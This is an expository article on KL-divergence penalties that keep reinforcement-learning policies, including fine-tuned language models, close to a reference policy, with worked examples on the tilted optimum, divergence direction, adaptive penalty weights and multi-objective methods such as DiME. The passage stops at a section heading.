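# Keeping a reinforcement-learning policy close to a reference policy: closeness as an objective beside reward

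## Reward, reference policy and divergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Engineers often add a second aim of staying close to an existing way of behaving, such as how people did the task in recorded examples or how a language model behaved before this training began. The usual method is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new behaviour moves away from the old. Such penalties appear in work on simulated robots, music generation and drug design, and they became a standard part of training chatbots on human preferences. Researchers agree far more on the formula for the penalty than on its purpose.

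### Policies and reference policies

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each possible action a in each situation, or state, s. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each action brings a reward r(s,a). The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards are usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the environment.

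The value function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It matters when an action's rewards come later. If the whole episode is a single action, Q is the reward.

The reference policy, written π_ref, is the policy that the trained one stays close to. In offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new, the reference is whatever behaviour produced the data. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can then sample actions from the data but cannot look up the reference's probability for an action it generates itself. If the reference is a pretrained language model, a frozen copy can give the probability of any text. For chatbots, the reference is most often the model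 after instruction tuning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though an earlier checkpoint from the same training can also serve.

The reference can also be a teacher policy trained beforehand on a related task. In *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization*, Mishra, Anand and colleagues (2023) found that such teachers helped simulated bodies learn faster, especially when there was no reward for partial progress. But some combinations of task and teacher limited the student's final performance.

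The reference can be a default policy that the system learns alongside the main one. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained one default policy across many tasks without giving it the identity of the current task. The ideal default is then a mixture of the policies for the separate tasks. Withholding information is essential because a default with all the information would do best by copying the main policy, and closeness to the default would then not constrain the main policy. A reference with no information at all gives every action the same probability, and closeness to that uniform policy amounts to a bonus for randomness, or entropy.

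### KL divergence and its two directions

Almost all of this work measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence is the average, over answers y drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the trained policy's probability for y divided by the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Lambert notes that it is not a true distance, although practitioners call it "KL distance", and swapping the two policies changes its value.

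Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. A policy that always answers C has a divergence KL(π‖π_ref) of log(1/0.05), about 3.0 nats. One that always answers A has a divergence of only 0.36 nats, because the reference policy usually answers A too. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), is infinite for both policies, because each gives zero probability to answers that the reference sometimes gives.

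Most authors call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse direction and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward one. Reverse KL penalizes the policy for doing what the reference would rarely do, while forward KL penalizes it for no longer doing what the reference does. Reverse KL is therefore called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a cluster of likely answers. *TMPO* (2026), a method for training image generators, overstates the contrast by describing collapse onto a single mode under reverse KL as free of penalty. An answer that the policy has dropped adds nothing to the sum, but its probability moves to other answers and increases their terms, which is why always answering C has a divergence of 3.0 nats.

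The direction of the divergence matters less when the divergence is small. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* applies to the forward direction, holds in both directions. If the divergence is δ nats, no single answer's probability has changed by more than √(δ/2). This limit is 0.35 at 0.25 nats and reaches 1 at 2 nats, where it no longer rules out any change.

Reinforcement learning normally uses reverse KL, which is convenient because it is an average over samples that the policy already produces during training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared reverse and forward KL on mathematical reasoning and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model too random for the task. The comparison used only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about other models or tasks.

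### The penalised objective and its optimum

Let the three answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Plain reward maximisation has an obvious solution: always answer C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse and stress that it does not depend on a faulty reward or on poor exploration. Even with a perfect reward, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers. In language models the symptoms are repetitive, less fluent text. The standard remedy is the penalised objective:

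J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E[r] is the expected reward under the trained policy. The penalty weight β, measured in reward per nat, is the gain in expected reward needed to offset one additional nat of divergence. As β approaches zero, the objective reduces to expected reward alone, and as β grows without limit, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. First, since both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, they combine into one:

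J(π) = E[ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Next, r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), which allows the reward to move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The expression in the lower part of the fraction would be a policy if its values summed to one. Call their actual sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper policy, π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then reads:

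J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_tilt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_tilt. So π_tilt is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π_tilt. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls it the "reward-tilted reference"; the shorter name is the tilted policy. For the three answers it gives:

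| | Reward | Reference | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.912 |
| Expected reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

At β = 1, the tilt multiplies C's probability by e², about 7.4, before normalization, but C is still the least likely answer because it started at 0.05. A, which earns no reward, remains the most likely by a small margin. At β = 0.25, the multiplier for C is e⁸, almost 3,000, and C becomes the most likely answer. Gains in reward also require increasingly more divergence from the reference policy. The first 0.25 nats raise expected reward by 0.46, while the next 2.3 nats raise it by only 1.1.

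The multiplication explains the complaint in *SAGE* (2026) that, in training on problems with checkable answers, correct solutions the reference rarely produces tend to stay neglected. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a correct answer that was a hundred times rarer than another remains a hundred times rarer. An answer with reference probability zero keeps probability zero. The optimum does not worsen the imbalance between correct answers, so if training concentrates further on the common ones, the cause is the training process.

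*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every action nonzero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. The proof covers only the exact optimum, which training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may well collapse when β is small, because a model that writes token by token can easily learn to produce one correct answer every time, whereas spreading its probability over all correct answers in the right proportions requires coordination at every branching point. This argument is a qualitative prediction, but it gives a reason not to assume that any particular trained model matches the tilted policy.

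Switching from the reverse to the forward penalty changes the optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the new optimum as β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three answers this gives about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 at β = 1, and 0.09, 0.06 and 0.85 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the forward penalty leaves 9% on answer A, compared with 0.4% under the reverse penalty. At β = 1, it raises the rare answer C more than the reverse penalty does, because it only weakly penalizes adding probability to answers that are rare under the reference policy. Under either penalty, the best answer takes nearly all the probability once β is small enough.

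### Penalties, budgets and long episodes

Designers can also set a divergence budget ε and maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. The solution is again a tilted policy, with β now the multiplier that makes the divergence equal the budget. A budget of 0.25 nats yields the middle policy in the table, and a budget of 2.5 nats yields the last one. In principle, every penalty weight corresponds to some budget.

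A fixed β and a fixed divergence budget behave differently when the rewards change. Doubling all three rewards while keeping β = 1 changes the optimal probabilities to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, and raises the divergence from 0.25 to 1.1 nats. With a budget of 0.25 nats, the policy would have stayed the same. Learned reward models have no natural scale, so the same β can restrict the policy by very different amounts in two projects. A budget, however, takes no account of whether the last nat added much reward or hardly any.

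Most episodes are longer than one action. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities is a sum over tokens. The divergence over an episode is therefore the expected sum of the per-token divergences, taken over texts sampled from the trained policy. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. A limit on the total allows a policy to depart sharply from the reference at one decisive token and nowhere else, which a limit on each token would forbid. KL figures are hard to compare when it is unclear whether they are sums or averages per token.

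In long episodes, the optimal policy is still a tilted version of the reference policy, but Q(s,a) replaces the reward in the exponent. At each step it is π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β), rescaled to sum to one, where Q includes future penalties as well as rewards. Tirumala and colleagues describe this policy as the reference behaviour specialised to the task.

### Anchors and trust regions

Many algorithms use a KL term as a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy from its most recent version. This is different from keeping the policy close to a reference policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a trust-region term to compute each update. They multiply the current policy by exp(Q/η), where η sets the step size, and then repeat the calculation from the improved policy. They treat closeness to a behavioural prior, a reference that encodes earlier knowledge of how to act,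 as a separate objective.

Starting from the reference probabilities for A, B and C, one trust-region update with η = 1 gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, exactly the anchored optimum at β = 1. An anchored policy would stay there however long training continued. The trust-region policy keeps changing, because each step multiplies by exp(r) again. After four steps it matches the last column of the table, and after ten it answers C more than 99.9% of the time. None of the first four steps is larger than 0.3 nats, and they sum to about 0.76, but the policy ends up 2.5 nats from the reference. Tirumala and colleagues note that a trust region limits the change at each iteration without necessarily constraining the final solution.

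The distinction matters in practice in 2026. Lambert reports that recent recipes for models that use tools over many turns, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty for diverging from a reference model, while much of the new work limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples.

### From control theory to language models

The KL penalty comes from control theory. In the mid-2000s, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* described a system that moves randomly by itself and a controller that can alter the probabilities of its next state, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered movement. Todorov interpreted this cost as a payment in which the controller sets a price for each possible next state and pays for the one that occurs. Using KL divergence as the cost made a hard optimisation problem solvable in closed form.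 His later paper, *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the example of a fair coin on which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The best controller reduces the probability of heads to 27%, because making the coin always land tails would increase the divergence cost by more than it reduced the expected cost of heads. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) extended the interpretation to whole trajectories and named this family of problems KL control.

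*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. Earlier learning algorithms in the family had measured divergence from the previous version of the policy or from a uniform policy. Jaques and colleagues measured it from a frozen copy of a network trained on 30,000 melodies, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network rewarded only for following the rules lost what it had learned from real songs, and the frozen copy assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

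Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model fitted to human choices between texts. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore let a controller adjust β towards a target:

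e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The controller raises the penalty weight β by up to 2% per update if the policy has drifted too far from the reference, and lowers it if the policy has moved too little. The target divergence was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, each 24 tokens long. The summarisation runs kept β fixed at 0.1 or 0.03. In a test with a known reward, the trained policies earned much less than the estimated optimum at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. Later work has refined the controller. For instance, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses β separately for each training example. But Lambert finds that common practice has returned to a small fixed β or to none.

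Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It acted as an entropy bonus, it kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid, and in the style tasks it was part of the task itself, since the labellers judged only style and something had to keep the text coherent. Four views of the closeness term have since developed. The first treats closeness as a goal with its own weight, which designers trade off against reward. The second treats the reference policy as a prior belief about good behaviour, which the reward updates. The third treats closeness as protection against unnoticed errors in the reward. The fourth treats it as a temporary training aid, useful while the policy is still learning and dispensable afterwards.

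## Closeness as a second objective beside the reward

Many of the techniques that made deep reinforcement learning faster or more reliable add an objective beside the task reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give entropy bonuses, imitating a teacher and staying close to recorded data as examples. These objectives often conflict with the reward, since a policy cannot copy a mediocre teacher exactly and also outperform it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues treat this conflict as part of the problem. In their view, designers should find out which compromises are available and then search for a good one or learn it, because fixing a penalty weight in advance means choosing a compromise before seeing the alternatives.

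The additions are similar enough that one can replace another. *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) replaces the entropy bonus in a standard algorithm with a fixed-weight term for closeness to a teacher. The method keeps the teacher's most likely action but gives its action distribution a fixed spread, so that the new term encourages exploration as well as imitation.

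### The two objectives

For offline learning, Abdolmaleki and colleagues write π_b for the reference policy and score every action on two objectives:

task: Q(s,a)

closeness: log( π_b(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The closeness score is positive for actions that the reference policy π_b takes more often than the trained policy π does, and negative for actions that it takes less often. Its average over the trained policy's actions is −KL(π‖π_b), so maximising this average minimises the reverse KL divergence. Unlike an ordinary reward, the score changes whenever the trained policy changes. Using a teacher as π_b gives the imitation case, and using a uniform policy gives the entropy bonus.

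Two objectives usually have no single best policy, but they have a Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. In the example with answers A, B and C, the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always answers B gets a reward of 1 at a divergence of 1.39 nats. It is not on the front, because a tilted policy gets the same reward at a divergence of only 0.47 nats.

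Linear scalarisation combines several objectives into one weighted sum. The penalised objective E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) is an example, with weight 1 on the task and β on closeness. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that existing offline and fine-tuning methods are multi-objective algorithms that use linear scalarisation, and that a better way of combining the objectives should improve them.

### One improvement step with a weighted sum

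Both their method and the weighted sum build on the single-reward policy-improvement algorithm in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018). The algorithm samples actions from the current policy, scores each one with Q and applies the trust-region update, which multiplies probabilities by exp(Q/η). It then trains the network to reproduce the new probabilities by ordinary supervised learning. It computes the temperature η from a KL limit on how far one step may move the policy. A second KL limit restricts how far the policy can move while the network fits the new probabilities, because they come from a few samples and an imperfect Q.

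Linear scalarisation changes only the score, which becomes Q plus β times the closeness objective. Up to rescaling, the improved policy q is then:

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( [ Q(s,a) + β · log( π_b(a|s)/π(a|s) ) ] / η )

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1−β/η) · π_b(a|s)^(β/η) · exp( Q(s,a)/η )

When η is larger than β, the improved policy is a compromise between the current policy and the reference policy, shifted towards actions of high value. If Q stays fixed and the step is repeated, the policy converges to the tilted policy, π_b · exp(Q/β). The temperature η affects only how fast it converges.

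Setting β equal to η makes the exponent on the current policy zero. The current policy drops out, and a single step leads straight to π_b · exp(Q/η). Fitting a network to this target means maximising

E[ exp( Q(s,a)/η ) / Z · log π_new(a|s) ], averaged over actions in the data

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is behavioural cloning, or training the policy to predict the recorded actions, except that actions with high values count for more. Two offline methods from 2020 use losses of this form: CRR (Critic Regularized Regression) and AWAC (Advantage Weighted Actor-Critic). They weight each action by its advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the state. The subtraction makes no difference after rescaling, since it is the same for every action in a state.

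The derivation shows that CRR and AWAC implicitly use one number to set both the size of the improvement step and the trade-off between reward and closeness, so changing the trade-off also changes the step size. It also shows that adding a closeness term and reweighting the data share a target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for any cloning loss that is a KL divergence. In practice, though, reweighting made the size of the gradients easier to control, and the value function's training error exploded in far fewer runs.

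### One improvement step with DiME

DiME, short for Distillation of a Mixture of Experts, is the alternative that Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose. Instead of adding the scores and then improving the policy, it improves the policy separately for each objective and combines the results:

task expert: q₁(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/η₁ )

closeness expert: q₂(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( log( π_b(a|s)/π(a|s) )/η₂ )

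With η₂ = 1, the current policy cancels out of the closeness expert, which becomes π_b itself. The final step trains one network to imitate both experts, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on closeness:

maximise (1−α) · E[ log π_new ] over actions from q₁ + α · E[ log π_new ] over actions from π_b

In DiME for offline learning, the part with weight 1−α is the same policy improvement that the 2018 algorithm would carry out for the task alone, and the part with weight α is plain behavioural cloning, with no weighting by value. Many other offline methods also add cloning to ordinary policy optimisation. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three common forms of the cloning term: squared error between actions, KL divergence, and the likelihood of the recorded actions. DiME uses the likelihood form.

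A network flexible enough to fit any probabilities would end each step at the mixture (1−α) · q₁ + α · π_b. DiME therefore averages probabilities, whereas the weighted sum multiplies them. Averaging keeps each action's probability at or above α times its reference probability. With α = 0.5, answer A's probability can never fall below 0.35, however poorly it scores, whereas the tilted policy at β = 0.25 gives it 0.004. Averaging also lets the policy take actions that the reference never takes, whereas multiplying keeps their probability at zero. Taking such actions is risky offline, where Q can be badly wrong for actions outside the data.

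DiME's cloning term also measures closeness in the forward direction, because it averages over the reference policy's actions. If the steps repeat with Q and η₁ fixed, the policy settles at α · π_b / (1 − (1−α) · exp(Q/η₁)/Z), where Z is now the average of exp(Q/η₁) under the settled policy. This has the same form as the optimum under a forward KL penalty, with exp(Q/η₁) in place of the reward. DiME therefore differs from the usual penalty partly in which divergence it uses, and a designer could get that part of the difference by changing the penalty in a weighted sum.

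### Multiplying the reward by ten

A fixed β restricts the policy less when rewards are larger, but the effect of DiME's α does not depend on their scale. Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and that β and η are both 1 in the weighted sum. For DiME, let α be 0.5 and let the task expert move up to 0.27 nats from the current policy, a limit that also gives η₁ = 1. After one step, with the original rewards and with rewards ten times larger, the probabilities are:

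| | Current policy | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, Q × 10 | DiME | DiME, Q × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Answer B | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| Answer C | 0.333 | 0.211 | 1.000 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

With the weighted sum, the step lowers C's probability before the reward is multiplied, because the reference policy rarely answers C. Multiplying the reward makes the closeness term tiny by comparison, and C gets all the probability. DiME's task expert is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) before and after the multiplication, so averaging it with the reference policy gives the same result.

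Multiplying Q by ten does not change DiME's result, because the KL limit sets the temperature. In the 2018 algorithm, the temperature η is the value that minimises ηε + η · log(mean of exp(Q/η)), where ε is the limit. Replacing Q by 10Q and η by 10η multiplies the whole expression by ten, so the minimum moves from η to 10η and Q/η stays the same. An automatic temperature does not fix the weighted sum, because it divides both terms by the same number and leaves their ratio ten times too large. With a limit of 0.036 nats per step, which matches the original weighted-sum step in the table, the weighted sum would give C 0.21 before the multiplication and 0.45 after it.

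DiME's predecessor, introduced by Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues in *A distributional view on multi-objective policy optimization*, already let practitioners state how much they care about each objective without first converting the objectives to common units. A divergence budget also avoids this conversion when closeness to a reference is the only extra objective, and DiME extends this benefit to any number of objectives.

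### The 2021 experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first compared DiME with a weighted sum of the objectives on a toy problem whose Pareto front bends inward. A weighted sum picks the point where a straight line, moving in from the best corner of the graph, first touches the set of achievable results. If the front bends inward, the line touches one of the ends whatever slope the weights give it, so no weights reach the compromises in the middle. DiME can reach them because it never combines the two scores into one number.

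The offline experiments used nine tasks from RL Unplugged, a benchmark of fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. DiME outperformed linear scalarisation on these tasks, but the methods were on par on tasks from D4RL, another offline benchmark, so the advantage depends on the tasks and datasets. It could also have several causes, because DiME, unlike CRR, averages instead of multiplying, improves on actions that the policy itself proposes, and has a trade-off weight that can be set separately from the step size.

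They also studied kickstarting, in which a student policy learns from the task reward and an existing teacher at the same time. The student outperformed its teacher when trained with the algorithms they derived for this setting. Imitation alone does not reward a student for doing better than its teacher.

The way they chose the best trade-off weakens the case for closeness as a goal. They trained policies with different weights and, for each task, picked the one with the highest task reward. Somebody who valued closeness for itself would sometimes accept a lower reward to get more of it, but this procedure never makes that trade. It treats the weight as a tuning setting whose best value depends on the task. The procedure may also be impossible in a real offline problem, because measuring each candidate's task reward means running it.

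### Leaving the choice open

If the right trade-off is unknown at training time, we can train a policy for every trade-off and choose later. LION, introduced in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), does this with a single network. As *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023) describes, LION first learns several models of the environment from the data, and a model of the behaviour that produced the data. It then simulates episodes, each with a randomly drawn trade-off λ that the policy receives as an extra input. At one end of the range the policy clones the data, and at the other it maximises estimated return regardless of the data policy.

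After training, the user adjusts λ. The 2022 experiments simulate a cautious user who starts at the conservative end, changes λ in steps of 0.05 and stops at the first drop in performance. With this strategy, LION led to much better final policies than the alternatives because its performance changed smoothly with λ. Training separate policies instead would require another training run for each setting and leave the user without a policy for the values in between.

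Here closeness is nearer to an objective in its own right, since the user may prefer a policy that resembles current practice even if its return is somewhat lower. But the cautious user in the experiment, who tries the policies in order of closeness, still judges every step by performance and decides on that basis when to stop. The 2023 paper goes on to automate the choice of λ.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) also warns that when a policy is retrained for each weight, a small change in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour. A network that takes the weight as an input has to fit all the settings together, which encourages gradual change, but it must also respond to that input. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a baseline policy that does not receive the weights as input. Such a policy can maximise the average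 result over all preferences and still give its user no control.

Robot researchers have applied the same technique to other sets of objectives. *AMOR* (2025) trains a policy for character control that takes the objective weights as input. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) does this for a walking humanoid with three objectives: following speed commands, yielding to outside forces, and regularisation. The user can therefore change the weight on regularisation as well as on the other two. By contrast, the offline method that *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) re-examines seeks a fair balance between several rewards, but controls closeness to the dataset through a separate setting, β, instead of including it among the objectives. A large β brings all the data weights near 1, which amounts to plain cloning.

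### Learning the weight

The other way to avoid fixing the trade-off is to adjust it during training. Earlier methods with a teacher lowered the imitation weight on a schedule, or trained a population of agents with different weights and kept the successful ones. Language-model training faces the same problem and uses some of the same methods. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) adds imitation of expert answers to reinforcement learning as an auxiliary objective, with a weight μ that starts high and decays. It also weights each token so that the model copies the expert answers less rigidly.

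*AMFT* (2025) learns μ. At intervals, its controller estimates how a small change in μ would affect later performance on validation problems, and moves μ in the direction estimated to improve it. These estimates take a lot of computation, so between them the controller uses the policy's randomness, which takes less computation to measure. It increases the weight on imitation to stabilise training when randomness is far above a target level, and reduces the weight when more exploration is needed.

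Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, learn the expert's influence from the return. Their method splits an episode into blocks of equal length and draws at random who acts throughout each one: the expert with probability λ, and otherwise the learner. The gradient of expected return with respect to λ depends on how much more an expert block earns than a learner block that starts from the same kinds of states, so λ grows while the expert earns more and shrinks once the learner does. The blocks are necessary because the outcome of any single action depends mostly on the actions that follow it.

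Return alone was not enough to remove the expert, because once the learner matches the expert, the gradient vanishes and λ stops changing. Affinita and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every block the expert plays. On 34 tasks, the expert's share fell to zero as the learner improved, faster for weaker experts, and the final policies matched or beat those trained without an expert. This withdrawal is partly built into the method by the penalty. The researchers still had to choose one weight separately for each benchmark, which sets how strongly the learner imitates the expert during expert blocks.

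Methods that learn the weight from reward or validation performance make it depend on how much closeness helps with the task. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) sets a weight for each action by estimating how the teacher's action would change the student's expected reward, compared with what the student would have done. The weight is positive if the action would raise expected reward and negative if it would lower it. The paper proves that this objective raises average reward, whereas ordinary imitation of the teacher can raise or lower it. Closeness and reward no longer have to be traded off, because the student follows the teacher only where doing so raises expected reward. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) likewise drops the separate KL term and uses the teacher's probabilities to decide how much each token of a successful answer should count in the reinforcement-learning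 update.

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) starts with the objective of matching a student to a teacher, then adds reward because the teacher is not always right. The optimum is the usual tilted policy with the teacher as the reference, the same formula as when closeness is added to reward. The paper proves that this policy improves on the teacher.

### More than bookkeeping?

That symmetry suggests that calling closeness an objective may be just another way of describing the penalty. The mathematics supports this when the reward is fixed and the policy can take any probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the front between expected reward and KL divergence from a base language model. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the divergence is convex, so the front never bends inward,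 and maximising reward under a limit on divergence is equivalent to maximising reward minus a penalty. Varying the penalty weight β from large to small recovers every point on the front.

They also found that the gain in reward at each point is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the three answers at β = 1, the divergences are 0.25 and 0.21 nats, so expected reward rises by 0.46. The gain can be estimated from the base model's own samples and their reward scores, so a designer can draw the front before training anything. The ordinary penalised objective is therefore enough to show the available compromises, which a designer needs when treating closeness as a second objective.

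On safety and summarisation tasks, the common training algorithms PPO, GRPO and DPO produced policies well short of this front. Best-of-N, which draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it. The weighted sum is thus the right objective, but training often fails to optimise it fully. Two algorithms used for the same trade-off can produce policies of quite different quality, so if a method like DiME performs better, that does not necessarily mean the weighted sum was the wrong objective.

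With several ordinary rewards, weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front if each policy must always take the same action in the same situation. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if policies may choose actions at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards, because random mixing fills in any inward bend in the front.

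Closeness to a reference runs into this problem when the policy has to be deterministic. Lower the reward for B in the running example from 1 to 0.7, and allow only policies that always give the same answer:

| | Reward | KL from reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always B | 0.7 | 1.39 |
| Always C | 2 | 3.00 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, since higher reward always comes with more divergence. A maximises the penalised objective when β is above 0.76, and C maximises it when β is below 0.76, but B is not the maximum for any β. B is the best choice under a divergence budget of 1.5 nats, so in this setting the budget and the penalty are no longer equivalent. Many robot policies have a milder version of the limitation. They output one preferred movement with some random spread around it, and cannot divide their probability between two distant movements. Language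 models can divide their probability between very different outputs, so this argument is much weaker for them.

Qiu and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that weighting the objectives cannot always select the desired trade-off. Suppose one action earns 0.2 on one objective and 0.8 on the other, and a second action earns the reverse. The expected scores of all random mixtures of the two lie on a straight line. With equal weights all the mixtures tie, and with any other weights one of the two actions scores highest, so no weights select a particular mixture. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each objective. KL divergence also removes the difficulty, because it is strictly convex. Each positive β has exactly one optimal policy, and a small change in β moves the exact optimum only slightly, so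 sudden jumps after retraining must come from the restricted policy or from training.

A single β can be too crude even when it reaches the whole front, because it penalizes a nat of divergence equally at every token. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead multiplies the penalty at each token by a measure of the pretrained model's certainty there, which gives the policy more freedom to explore where the pretrained model was unsure. This did better than the standard penalty on addition problems, for models pretrained on numbers of up to 7, 9, 11 or 13 digits. If only total divergence matters, the change can only worsen the trade-off, since the standard penalty already gives the most reward for a given divergence. The change makes sense if some departures from the reference matter more than others, but then the quantity to trade against reward is no longer the plain KL divergence.

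Some designers want the task to take priority over the regularisers instead of trading them off with fixed weights. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) computes a separate update direction for the task and each regulariser, then removes any part of a regulariser's direction that works against the task. Suppose the task's update is (1, 0) and a regulariser's is (−2, 1). Adding them gives (−1, 1), which makes the task worse. Removing the conflicting −2 first gives (1, 1), which keeps the full task update and the part of the regulariser's update that does not oppose it. A smaller fixed weight would also have protected the task, but it would have weakened the regulariser even when there was no conflict.

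Treating closeness as an objective also shows how it can conflict with other goals. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) considers a model that should earn a high reward and almost never produce certain bad outputs. The policy that maximises the penalised return still gives those outputs some probability, and lowering that probability further reduces the penalised return. In the experiments, penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, so the paper used a weight of 10 to study the trade-off.

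A point on the front shows how much a policy differs from the reference, but not in what way. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* uses a modified version of a standard treasure-hunting task to show that policies with similar scores can behave very differently, and proposes flagging such pairs for people to inspect. Similarly, two language models could have the same reward and the same divergence of 10 nats even though training changed the tone of one and the factual claims of the other.

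Whether closeness deserves its own weight depends on why the designer wants it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives training. A designer who wants closeness for that reason should be willing to give it up whenever direct tests show that the ability is intact. The weight reflects a real preference for closeness only if the designer would still give up some reward for it after seeing those results.

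## Closeness when acting like people is the goal

Designers have the best reason to give up reward for closeness when the task includes fitting in with people. Departing from human behaviour is then itself a failure, which the reward often does not measure. A simulated driver that does not drive like a person is of little use for testing a self-driving car, even if it reaches its destination quickly. In a cooperative card game, a player who ignores the usual meaning of a hint can lose the game for the whole team.

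### Why reward cannot choose a convention

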